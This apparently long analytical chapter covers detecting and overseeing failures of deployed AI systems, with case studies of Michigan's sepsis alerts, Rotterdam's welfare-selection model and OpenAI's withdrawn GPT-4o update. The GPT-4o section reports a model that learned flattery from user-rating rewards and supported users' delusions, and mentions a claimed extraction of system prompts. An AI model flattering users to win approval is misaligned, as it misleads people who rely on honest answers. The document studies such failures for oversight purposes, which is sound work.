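Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that differ from those a system was built for, so it doesn't have to wait for outcomes. A simple score for a single measurement x is its distance from the training average μ, in standard deviations σ:

s(x) = |x − μ| / σ

The detector flags a case if s(x) is greater than a threshold t. For several measurements, engineers often use the Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for correlations between them.

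Suppose that patients in the training data took 18 breaths a minute on average, with a standard deviation of 4. Patients with a new disease average 26, with the same spread. If 20 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have the new disease and both groups follow a normal curve, the detector gives these results:

| Threshold t | Breathing rates flagged | New-disease patients missed (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) |
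|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 14 or above 22 | 3 | 311 |
| 2 | Below 10 or above 26 | 10 | 45 |
| 3 | Below 6 or above 30 | 17 | 3 |

A lower threshold catches more of the new patients but raises more false alarms. Engineers can estimate the number of false alarms in advance from old data. But they have to choose a threshold without a similar estimate of how many new patients it will miss, because that depends on how the new disease affects people's breathing.

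Some failures occur on inputs that look familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car that reads European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car was designed for. A rare European sign is within them, but the training images may contain too few examples of it. The car may also fail to learn a sign because of the training settings its engineers chose. A distance score should flag the Chinese sign and may flag the rare one, but it is unlikely to flag a sign that the car failed to learn despite many training examples.

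A model's own confidence, used as an alternative score, would miss confident errors like the one about the white dog, although it needs no extra computation. Unfamiliar cases can cause many errors. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2019 competition to classify skin lesions in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across diagnoses) was 82.0% on familiar data and 58.8% on a more varied set. Diagnoses missing from the training data were particularly difficult.

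Detectors can also compare whole batches of cases, which makes small shifts easier to see. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a simulation with retinal photographs, found that effective tools for this exist. It adds that an outside auditor might find these tools harder to use than the manufacturer would, because using them requires technical knowledge of the product.

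### Audits, complaints and patterns of use

In a random audit, experts review a sample of cases whether or not anything looks wrong. If a share q of all cases contains a fault, the chance that a sample of n cases includes at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A random sample of 300 cases has a 95% chance of including a fault that affects 1% of cases, but only a 26% chance of including one that affects 0.1%. Random audits are therefore well suited to finding fairly common faults that nobody anticipated, provided the reviewers can recognise the error when they see it. Random selection can also reveal outcomes that the model's decisions would otherwise prevent anyone from observing. For example, a lender could approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom its model would reject and see how many repay, although some will default.

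Complaints take less work to collect and can reveal rare faults, but they come only from people who notice that something is wrong. They are therefore a better guide to false alarms than to misses. A nurse notices an alert for a healthy patient, but if the model fails to give an alert for a sick patient, the screen looks normal and the nurse may never learn of the mistake.

When organisations pool incident reports, as some laws now require for serious cases, people can find connections between events that seemed unrelated to those who witnessed them. A developer with millions of users can also use software to group conversations by topic and track the size of each group. If the share of conversations about medication rose from 1% to 4% in a year, the developer would know to test the model's medical advice more thoroughly, though the count wouldn't show whether the advice was good.

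### The sepsis alerts that nurses stopped

The Epic Sepsis Model's score represents a patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours. Michigan's threshold for hospital inpatients was 6, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. If the scores are accurate, 94 of every 100 patients who score exactly 6 will not develop sepsis in that time. False alerts were therefore normal, but in spring 2020 the nurses noticed and reported that there were too many alerts to cope with.

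The hospital's committee for clinical AI, headed by Karandeep Singh, switched the alerts off three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived. With a simple chart of the share of patients who set off an alert, the committee might have noticed the problem earlier. In the 24 hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, this share had stayed at 9–10% for eight weeks. It was 11% in the week after the first case, 15% a week later and 21% a week after that. The total number of alerts showed the change less quickly because the hospitals were emptying. Two weeks after the first case it was 1,042 a day, not far above its earlier peak of 983. These figures combine all the hospitals, so Michigan's own chart may have looked different.

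The committee acted without having established the cause, and published accounts still differ. Finlayson, Singh and colleagues wrote in July 2021 that the alerts were spurious and that the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That November, Wong, Singh and colleagues wrote only that accuracy might have fallen. This claim is safer because they had not measured accuracy.

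Cancelled operations account for only part of the rise from 9% to 21%. Even if none of the patients who stayed away would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14%.

If the relationship between fever and sepsis did change, out-of-distribution detection could easily have missed it, because a COVID-19 patient's temperature is not unusual for a hospital. The nurses' complaints revealed the problem because the change produced more alerts. If it had instead led the model to miss more cases of sepsis, there would have been fewer alerts and probably nobody would have complained.

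The model also had not earned the trust that computational reliabilism requires. Although hospitals had widely adopted it, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that an outside validation found it caught only 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct.

### The chatbot update that users rejected

Before OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they didn't identify flattery as the problem. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but no test that could block a release measured it. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

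The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Staff monitored usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) reports that before the withdrawal, many users had complained of excessive flattery, and some had complained that ChatGPT supported outright delusions.

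OpenAI gave its account of the causes afterwards. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, the company gave a more detailed but still tentative explanation. The model update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

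According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the withdrawal and found differences that could account for the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, so the differences may have been part of the fix.

User approval was a poor test of this update because it had also helped to train the model, and a model that learns to please people tends to get good ratings from them. Written complaints were more useful because users could describe what they disliked. They could also see the flattery in the replies without any explanation of the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the behaviour contradicted the company's published rules for its models. A nurse has no comparable way to see that a sepsis alert is wrong.

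Like Michigan's committee, OpenAI stopped the problem before it knew the cause, and lost whatever improvements the update contained. But OpenAI could return to an earlier version that worked, whereas a hospital facing a new disease may have no suitable older model.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Buijsman argues that there is reason to want explanations even if only outcomes matter. The decisions people make with an AI system can be more or less accurate than the system itself. Experiments show that people often reject good advice and follow bad advice. In one that Buijsman cites, professional recruiters did worse with an AI that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, because they put in less effort. A hospital or agency that measures only the model's accuracy would miss this. But a reliabilist can reply that overseers should measure the accuracy of the final decisions instead.

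Buijsman's argument about correcting mistakes is harder to answer that way. Someone may accept all the facts behind a decision and dispute only the reasoning. An applicant might agree that she changed jobs twice in a year but deny that this makes her a credit risk. She can't make that argument unless someone can tell her that the job changes counted against her. Accuracy figures for the whole system don't help, since a system that is right about most people can still be wrong about her. He adds that people have an interest in being able to present and defend their own case even if the outcomes would be the same without it.

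An organisation also needs to know why a mistake happened if it wants to prevent the next one. Sometimes the outputs are enough to work this out. When Tesla cars slowed down for the full moon, it was easy to guess that the software had confused a round, yellowish light with a traffic signal. Buijsman expects most mistakes to be subtler. He concedes that hoping for targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking, because engineers can often do little except retrain a model on different data. He also concedes that current explanations of AI systems fall short of what his argument requires. Finally, he accepts that the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject an opaque system if it still leads to better final outcomes.

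### When the past is a poor guide

A good record is evidence about the kinds of case that produced it. If a share m of current cases is of a new kind, the system's accuracy is

A = (1 − m) × A_old + m × A_new

Testing on old cases measures only A_old. If A_old is 95% and 20% of current cases are new, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 76%, if the system gets every new case wrong, to 96%, if it gets them all right. Outcome tracking will eventually narrow this range, but some people may have been harmed by then.

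AI models often lose accuracy in new settings. A review of 86 radiology models, cited in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, found that 81% performed worse on external data, nearly a quarter of them substantially. Accuracy can also fall over time. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89 than it had in the earlier period.

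Durán tries to account for new conditions by defining reliability as a tendency to produce true results across an appropriate range of cases, not just a track record. This is a better definition, but overseers still need evidence to estimate that tendency, and a new disease can make it unclear which range is appropriate. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity is a problem partly because it can make it harder to ensure that a model will work in a new setting.

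Explanations don't remove this difficulty, because attributions can stay the same when the meaning of an input, such as a fever, changes. An explanation could still have helped Michigan diagnose the problem. The doctors on the committee knew that a virus was causing fevers, so if they had also known that fever was behind most of the new alerts, they might quickly have suspected the reason. They could then have considered a narrower remedy, such as a different threshold for patients with COVID-19. This is speculation, but it fits the earlier finding that explanations are better at narrowing down a suspicion than at creating one.

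### Giving opaque systems a different job

Buijsman proposes giving an opaque system a job in which people can explain the final decision without it, instead of asking them to check its answers. One of his examples is a sepsis tool that suggests possible diagnoses and further tests but does not estimate whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor interprets the test results and can use them to justify the diagnosis. If a new disease appears, a bad suggestion wastes a test, but the doctor's reasoning can still be corrected. However, the tool might never suggest the test that would reveal the new disease.

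Another example is a health insurer that automatically pays claims with a high enough score. Employees assess all other claims without AI, so a person can explain every rejection. But if a new type of fraud starts to get high scores, no employee will see those claims unless the insurer also checks a sample of its automatic payments. Buijsman's insurer does make regular checks, and in a changing environment these are essential to the design.

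In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan separately, and the hospital called the patient back for more tests if either flagged it. This found more cancers than the usual pair of radiologists and took much less of radiologists' time. Suppose the radiologist and the AI each miss 20% of cancers, independently of one another, so both miss 4%. If new scanners then cause the AI to miss 60%, the share that both miss triples to 12%. However well the radiologist explains her own decisions, her explanations would not reveal the change, but the confirmed cancers would, because the share of them that the AI flagged would fall from 83% (0.8 ÷ 0.96) to 45% (0.4 ÷ 0.88). An overseer can calculate this without knowing how the AI reads a scan, but only because the radiologist reads every scan without seeing the AI's answer.

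## Hazards outside the model in a Rotterdam welfare system

The Swedish check works because of how the hospital organises its work. The way people organise work around a model can also create hazards, and an explanation of the model may miss them. Rotterdam used a model to decide which welfare recipients to investigate, and the city has released enough information about it to show which hazards explanations could have revealed.

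### Accidents as failures of control

System safety is a field of engineering that studies accidents in systems made up of people, software and institutions. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the ideas of Nancy Leveson, one of the field's pioneers, to AI. In system safety, a hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss when the surrounding conditions are bad enough. In 2016, a Tesla driver died when neither he nor the car's Autopilot braked for a truck crossing the highway. Investigators found that Autopilot could not identify the truck and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. The hazard was the combination of these two faults, because an attentive driver might have made up for Autopilot's failure to identify the truck.

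Leveson treats accidents as failures of control. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. It needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act on the process it controls, feedback about the state of that process, and a model of how the process works. People who share control with an AI also need a model of how the AI behaves. Explanations mainly help people form this model of the AI. They can't supply a missing safety limit or give anyone the power to act.

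Analysts look for hazards by mapping who controls what and asking how each control action could go wrong. An action may be missing or unsafe, or it may come at the wrong time, last too long, or end too soon.

### How Rotterdam chose whom to investigate

Rotterdam pays long-term benefits to people who can work but have no job and no longer qualify for unemployment insurance. Dutch law requires cities to re-examine recipients periodically. If Rotterdam chose people at random, each would be re-examined about once every six years on average. From 2017 to 2021, the city also used a model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to find people who might be receiving too much.

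Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes the 2020–21 version of the model, which the journalists obtained from the city. It was a gradient boosting machine that added up 500 small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. Its 315 features included age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The model gave each of about 30,000 recipients a score between 0 and 1, and in an average year the city investigated the 1,000 with the highest scores. Some only had to show documents, but investigators searched the homes of others. Even small errors could lead to a demand for repayment or the loss of the benefit.

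*Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model led to 22% of the city's fraud investigations in 2019. The city objects to the term "fraud investigations". In a letter to the council, *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023), it describes a re-examination as a periodic interview that mostly corrects mistakes, and says its actual fraud investigations never used an algorithm.

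Consultants interviewed recipients and recorded much of the data. A research team maintained the model and produced a ranked list, a selection team filtered the list, and a third team did the investigations. Other staff handled complaints and privacy. Two departments shared the model, and it was unclear which was responsible for it.

Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the developers' own report, describes a pilot of an earlier version of the system. Investigators who did not know how each person had been chosen ended or reclaimed benefits in 40.4% of 151 high-scoring cases and 30.7% of 101 random ones. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but high scorers lost their benefits entirely more often (22.5% of cases against 8.9%).

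Buszydlik and colleagues used their map of the system to derive five scenarios in which control could fail. They asked what explanations could do about each one, assuming the explanations were faithful and meaningful.

| Scenario | How control fails | Most promising explanation | Could it mitigate the hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor data | Unsafe action: the model learns from biased or unsuitable data | Ranking of features | No, but it may prompt staff to reconsider the data |
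| Misread outputs | Missing action: staff can't tell when to overrule the model | Graphs of feature effects, or unusual cases | Partly |
| No notice | Missing action: nobody tells recipients how the city selected them | None | No |
| Unreliable complaints | Late action: complaints arrive after the harm has begun | Advice on how to lower one's score | Partly |
| Repeated investigation | Unsafe action: the system selects people it has already cleared | None | No |

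By this count, explanations could reasonably mitigate two of the five hazards. But they can also help overseers by revealing hazards that someone else must then remove, and the city's own records contain examples.

### Poor data

The developers trained the model on past investigations, many of which had started with a tip or had targeted a particular group. People under 27 made up 6.9% of welfare recipients but only 0.4% of the training data, which contained 52 of them. A representative sample would have contained about 880. Age was nonetheless the most important feature, and younger people got higher scores. A ranking of features would have shown that the model relied on age but not that it had learned about people under 27 from 52 examples, which a count of ages in the training data would have shown.

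The developers' labelling of the data could also have biased the model. Early in the project, they labelled anyone investigated several times as a violator if at least one investigation had found a violation. If each investigation had an independent 25% chance of finding one, somebody investigated three times would have a 58% chance of being labelled a violator (1 − 0.75³), compared with 25% for somebody investigated once. If the city had investigated residents of one neighbourhood more often than those of others, they would have looked less honest than they were. An explanation could show that the model penalised the neighbourhood, but not that the labelling was the cause.

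An explanation that ranks features by importance can draw attention to questionable ones, but people have to judge whether using them is legally and morally acceptable. The 50 most important features included several that an advisory commission considered inappropriate for choosing whom to investigate. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*, a report by the city's audit office, warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results.

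Combinations of features are harder to check. The 315 features form 49,455 pairs, too many for anyone to examine a graph of each. A profile such as "struggling single mother" involves about five features, and there are about 25 billion possible sets of five.

Overseers don't have to search them all, however. Lighthouse Reports tested features one at a time and interviewed more than a dozen people who had been through investigations, then used the results to choose a few profiles. For each profile, the journalists gave everyone in a copy of the training data the same traits and ran the model again. A partial dependence plot, a standard explanation method, measures the effect of a feature in the same way. People were more than twice as likely to be flagged with poor Dutch as with good Dutch, and more than five times as likely with the traits of a migrant mother as with the opposite traits.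 The journalists found these differences because they already had an idea of where to look. They did not have the results of the investigations, so they couldn't tell whether the model was also wrong more often about these groups.

The developers discovered one data fault through a rule the model had learned. An early version treated living outside Rotterdam as a sign that a benefit was unlawful. The pattern was real, but the city would never have granted a benefit to somebody it knew lived elsewhere. They concluded that staff had most likely corrected these addresses after an investigation, so the model was using information the city would not have beforehand. They rebuilt the data to show what the city had known before each investigation. As with asthma and pneumonia, the explanation raised suspicion because it contradicted what its readers knew. The report warns that the same fault could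 go unnoticed in other fields, where the resulting rule might look reasonable.

### A list of scores without reasons

The selection team was supposed to catch the model's mistakes. Under the 2018 plan, it would receive a ranked list with an identification number and a risk score for each person. According to the plan, the scores were hard to interpret and staff should not use them for further analysis. With this list, the team could remove people whose benefits had already ended, but it would have little basis for judging whether the model was wrong about someone.

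Buszydlik and colleagues think explanation research addresses this hazard more directly than the others, though each method they discuss has a weakness. A simpler surrogate model would not be completely faithful to the original model. Graphs could cover only a small share of the possible interactions. Showing typical and atypical cases might draw attention to vulnerable groups but would not show how the model reached its scores.

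In the pilot, a ranking of features helped the developers understand why the selection team had removed 242 of the 700 people on the pilot lists, far more than expected. Outdated data explained part of this, but the developers also found that 8% of the high scorers had left welfare for work or study, compared with 3% of the random group. Most of the nine dominant features measured contact with the city, such as appointments and documents. The developers suspected that frequent contact came before both violations and new jobs, and that the model had learned only the link to violations. The ranking suggested this cause after a count had revealed the problem. Without the ranking, the city might have gone on investigating people who were about to start work.

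Explanations for the recipients were less promising. Buszydlik and colleagues used a common algorithm to generate counterfactuals for the Rotterdam model, and some changed as many as 70 features. A recipient could not act on such an explanation or easily judge whether it made sense. An algorithm that strictly limits the number of changes might produce shorter counterfactuals, but there may be no short and realistic counterfactual for some people.

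### Recipients who did not know about the model

The city did not tell recipients when the model had selected them. Even an ideal explanation can't help people who don't know there is anything to explain, so recipients first needed a sentence in a letter saying that the model had selected them. The audit office also found that recipients could not get a clear view of the algorithm's role in their invitation.

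According to the city's letter, consultants conducted every re-examination in the same way, whether the model or a random draw had selected the person. That may have made the interviews fairer, but it doesn't help investigators oversee the selection. Suppose an investigator sees ten people in a row whose benefits are in order. If she knows that the model chose all ten, she can report a possible fault, but otherwise she may think it was chance. In the pilot, the city had a good reason to hide the selection method, since knowing it could have influenced the investigators. In regular use, the city could have revealed it after each case was closed.

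Complaints would not reliably have filled this gap. People who depend on a benefit for food and rent have good reason not to complain about the office that pays it, so complaints may come long after the harm has started. It is also hard to argue that a score is unfair without knowing what went into it.

Buszydlik and colleagues think algorithmic recourse could help. This means advice on how a person can get a better result from a model, such as by keeping appointments or reporting changes on time. It could have worked to some extent in Rotterdam, where missed appointments were the third most important feature, but the most important was age, which nobody can change. The advice could also make the scores less informative, since someone who receives too much money can keep appointments as well as anyone else.

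Recipients also can't ask for advice on recourse if they have never heard of the model, so explanations mitigate the complaints hazard only if the city first starts telling them about it. The city's failure to tell them is one of the three hazards that explanations cannot fix.

### The same people again

A person should be less likely to be investigated again after an investigation finds nothing wrong. But if their features hardly change, the model will give them much the same score the next time. Suppose the city picks 1,000 of 30,000 recipients in each of two rounds. Random selection would pick about 33 people both times, while selection by unchanged scores, with no other rule, would pick the same 1,000. This would burden those people unfairly even if the scores were reasonable each time. The city would also learn little about everyone else, so it could miss a new kind of violation spreading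 among people whom the model ranks low.

Buszydlik and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot meaningfully address this hazard, because the process needs to change and an explanation only describes the model. They considered technical remedies, such as a stricter threshold for people who had already been investigated, but thought a simple administrative rule would be clearer and would make it easier to hold the city accountable.

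The 2018 report nonetheless shows that people can use an explanation to notice the hazard. The number of earlier investigations ranked fifth among the model's features. The developers found that everyone in the pilot's high-scoring group already appeared in the city's fraud records, compared with 30.6% of the random group, though some of these entries may have been only tips. The developers warned that the model could keep returning the same people, overlook new violations and reinforce its own pattern. They suggested separate models for people with and without a history of violations.

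The developers had thus noticed and understood the danger three years before the city withdrew the model. Even so, the city examined some recipients several times while the model was in use. A better explanation would have added little, because intervention was the step that failed.

### How much weight the count can bear

The two-in-five finding comes from a single case, which Buszydlik and colleagues reconstructed from documents after the welfare department declined an interview. They also chose the system boundary and the scenarios, and they acknowledge that other analysts might reach somewhat different conclusions. For example, splitting "poor data" into biased samples and unsuitable features would change the result to two in six. None of their scenarios involves an action that lasts too long, although the model was used for about four years without officially leaving the pilot stage.

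The verdicts assume ideal explanations. If an ideal explanation can't remove a hazard, a real one can't either, but a real one may fail where an ideal one would succeed, as the counterfactuals with 70 changes did. Two in five therefore probably overestimates what explanations could have mitigated. It is also a poor estimate of what they could have revealed, since a learned rule exposed the address fault and a ranking of features pointed to the repeated investigations. Whatever the count, the missing notice to recipients is enough to establish the broader claim that there are hazards no explanation of a model can address.

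Amsterdam, by comparison, tried a model that people could read. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an additive model, similar to the one Caruana's team built for pneumonia, with only 15 features and therefore 105 pairs of features. In a first test, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. The city reweighted the training data, which removed much of the bias against applicants with a migration background. But in a live pilot in summer 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The city shelved it that November.

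Nobody could have seen this reversal from the model's graphs alone, because the share of people wrongly flagged also depends on who applies and whether their applications are in order. The city found it by comparing outcomes between groups. In Amsterdam, a readable model solved the problem of too many features but did not make the system fair.

Weak follow-up also occurs outside Rotterdam. *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (Gemeente Utrecht, 2025) reports that Utrecht often fails to follow up on or monitor the risks of its algorithms, and applies its own guidelines inconsistently.

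### What would have to change instead

To improve the data, Rotterdam could train and test its model on people chosen at random. It had started to do this by 2018, when it had completed about 1,000 of 3,000 planned investigations in a random study and found violations in 16%. The drawback of random selection is that many people are investigated needlessly, as were 84 of every 100 in that study. The city also needed to settle which features were acceptable before training, and to compare how often the model flagged different groups. It had code to make this comparison by gender, age, district and relationship status, but told Lighthouse Reports that the code had never been used. Choosing better features might not have been enough, because the city changed its selection of features four times before it gave up on the model.

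The simplest fix is to tell people how they were selected. The invitation could state the selection method and list a person to contact. The case file could also record the method so that staff can later compare the results.

A fixed waiting period would limit repeated investigations. The selection team already had a rule against choosing anyone investigated in the past year, but the 2018 report found that the team did not apply it consistently. Software could enforce the rule before the list reached the team, with an exception for specific new evidence. If the city also kept choosing a share of cases at random, it would continue to learn about people the model ranks low.

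The audit office found that no one had overall responsibility for the city's algorithms, and the city accepted all six of the office's recommendations. In a July 2021 plan, the city proposed to hire an algorithm expert, give privacy officers a larger role and set up an advisory board (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2021). It began developing a successor to the model but had paused the work by the summer of 2023, so it never found out whether the new arrangements would have made such a model safe.

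## The power, attention and time to intervene

The Rotterdam developers warned about repeated investigations, but their warning protected nobody, because overseers need more than knowledge of a danger. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers are effective only if they meet four conditions.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How it can fail |
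|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that really changes the system or its effects | The stop button doesn't work, or the organisation ignores reports by default |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to reduce it | The overseer doesn't know that a new disease has changed what a score means |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | The work is so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it |
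| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce risk, with due regard for other interests | An overseer who must prevent unfair hiring is also the manager who must hire the top scorers |

Explanations mainly support epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues chart how 16 factors usually affect the four conditions. They link methods that make a system understandable, such as explanations and log files, only to epistemic access, while training supports all four conditions. Epistemic access depends on 14 of the 16 factors, including expertise, tiredness and time pressure, so explanations are only one of many influences on it.

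The chart reflects the team's judgment rather than measurements, and it may understate how much explanations help. Sterz and colleagues note that overseers who have to file a report after every override may accept a bad output if they can't justify rejecting it. An explanation that showed a clear fault would give them a justification, so it might improve their intentions as well as their knowledge.

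The team also argues that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for reducing a risk. By this standard, an organisation that gives an overseer no means to act can't fairly blame them for the harm that follows. People seem to sense this. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less connected to a drone crash than those who had one. They also felt less knowledgeable, so a lack of power may make people less confident that they understand a situation.

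### Watching for rare faults

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Organisations automate a task because a machine does it better than people, and then ask people to catch the machine's mistakes. Automation can also make the remaining parts of the job harder and cause people's skills to decline. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) applies her argument to public agencies and argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own.

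In a medical trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), physicians scored 76% on written cases with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. These physicians would have been poor judges of when to overrule the model. But people who are less accurate than a system on ordinary cases can still have information that the system lacks. Michigan's nurses and doctors knew that a pandemic had begun, and the sepsis model had no input for that.

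Such knowledge helps only if overseers are paying attention. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of looking for information. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the system gave no alert. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to attend to other tasks while a system works well. If nothing goes wrong for a long time, this habit can turn into what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness".

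*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) adds that severe failures may be too rare to correct people's trust. Suppose a reviewer has seen 10,000 outputs, of which 100 were wrong. Conditions then change, and 20 of the next 200 are wrong. The error rate has risen from 1% to 10%, but the rate across all the outputs the reviewer has seen is still only 1.2%. Someone who relies on a general impression of the system will hardly notice the change, but a chart of the last 200 outputs would show it.

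Gaube and colleagues note that people are also bad at watching passively for long periods. Reviewing every case is not much better. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

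Participants were happier when they focused on borderline grades, the AI's known weaknesses or tests they enjoyed marking. This may keep overseers motivated, but it is risky when conditions change, because new faults may appear in other tests. Participants also wanted a clear account of their duties, contact with other overseers, and insight into how the AI reached its grades, but explanations would provide only the last of these.

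### Skills that fade with use of the system

Overseers who stop doing a task themselves may lose the skill they need to judge it. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas. According to Zhou's summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), doctors working without the tool found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

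The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a real loss of skill within three months would be alarming. However, the two groups of patients differed, and the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which can strongly affect how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, adds that the doctors did about twice as many colonoscopies after the tool arrived, so they may simply have paid less attention to each one.

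A longer Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found no decline. It followed one centre for three years and compared 2,356 patients examined with a detection tool to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In examinations without the tool, doctors who had started with high detection rates maintained them, and the other doctors' rates did not change significantly. The centres in both studies still did some examinations without AI, so neither study shows what happens to doctors who use it every time.

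Sánchez treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing, which seems right. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in a US survey worried about skill loss, but these figures measure concern rather than skill.

Even a real loss of skill may not always matter. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine quoted by Rosenbluth, observes that many old skills have become obsolete without harm. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist, replies that AI is different because algorithms perform differently as the world changes, so people need to supervise them over the long term. Ahmad's point is stronger for oversight, because an overseer would use the skill in question to notice these changes.

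Good results with a tool can also conceal a loss of skill. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of US veterans' hospitals in which detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% after the hospitals received AI devices. An accompanying editorial warned that such a device could hide trainees' lack of skill until somebody removed the device. A hospital that measures only assisted performance doesn't know how well its staff would cope without the tool. It could find out by scheduling some unassisted examinations and tracking their results separately.

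### How much one reviewer can catch

Skilled and attentive overseers still run out of time. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a day with an AI system and employs one reviewer, who spends two minutes on each case. In an eight-hour day the reviewer can check 240 cases, or 2.4%. If a new fault then affects 0.1% of cases, or 10 people a day, a random sample of 240 will include an affected case about once every four days (240 × 0.001 = 0.24 a day). By then the fault will have affected about 42 people, even if the reviewer recognises it at once.

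More generally, if the reviewer checks a share s of all cases and recognises the fault in a share r of the affected cases they see, then on average

people affected before the fault is recognised = 1 / (s × r)

The number of people affected before the fault turns up does not depend on how often the fault occurs. A fault ten times rarer would take about 42 days to turn up instead of four, but it would still have affected about 42 people by then. Explanations can change both s and r, because they take time to read and may make faults easier to recognise.

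| Situation | Cases checked a day | Share of faults recognised | People affected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect recognition | 240 | 100% | 42 |
| Imperfect recognition | 240 | 50% | 83 |
| An explanation adds a minute and doesn't help | 160 | 50% | 125 |
| An explanation adds a minute and helps | 160 | 75% | 83 |
| An explanation saves a minute | 480 | 50% | 42 |

When a check takes two minutes, an explanation that adds a minute of reading must increase the share of errors a reviewer recognises by half, or the reviewer will catch fewer errors per hour. An explanation that halves the checking time is as valuable as a second reviewer, as long as the faster check is equally good.

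These figures are optimistic, since one odd case can look like bad luck. If the reviewer reports a problem only after seeing three such cases, the fault will have affected about 125 people by then, even if the reviewer recognizes every faulty case they see. Three reviewers who each see one case and don't compare notes may report nothing.

Software can select the cases that most need review, which Sterz and colleagues count as an aid to epistemic access. In one method they describe, a model produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person decides. This probability is guaranteed only if new cases resemble those used to calibrate the method, so after an unforeseen change the system may act on wrong answers without review. The agency could guard against this by also checking some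 cases at random. But if the reviewer checks 200 cases a day that the software selects and only 40 random ones, a fault in cases the software never selects will affect about 250 people before a check finds it.

Even after somebody recognises the fault, it affects 10 more people each day until it is stopped. If only a committee that meets weekly can stop it, up to 70 more people may be affected during the wait, which is more than the fault had affected by the time a perfect reviewer found it. Letting the reviewer pause the affected decisions immediately could then prevent more harm than any improvement in explanations.

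### Choosing a response

An intervention can be as small as correcting one output or as large as withdrawing the system. Larger interventions usually need more people to agree. The times below are approximate.

| Response | What overseers need to know | Who usually decides | Time | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override one output | That this output is wrong | The person handling the case | Seconds to minutes | The fault continues in other cases, or the output was right |
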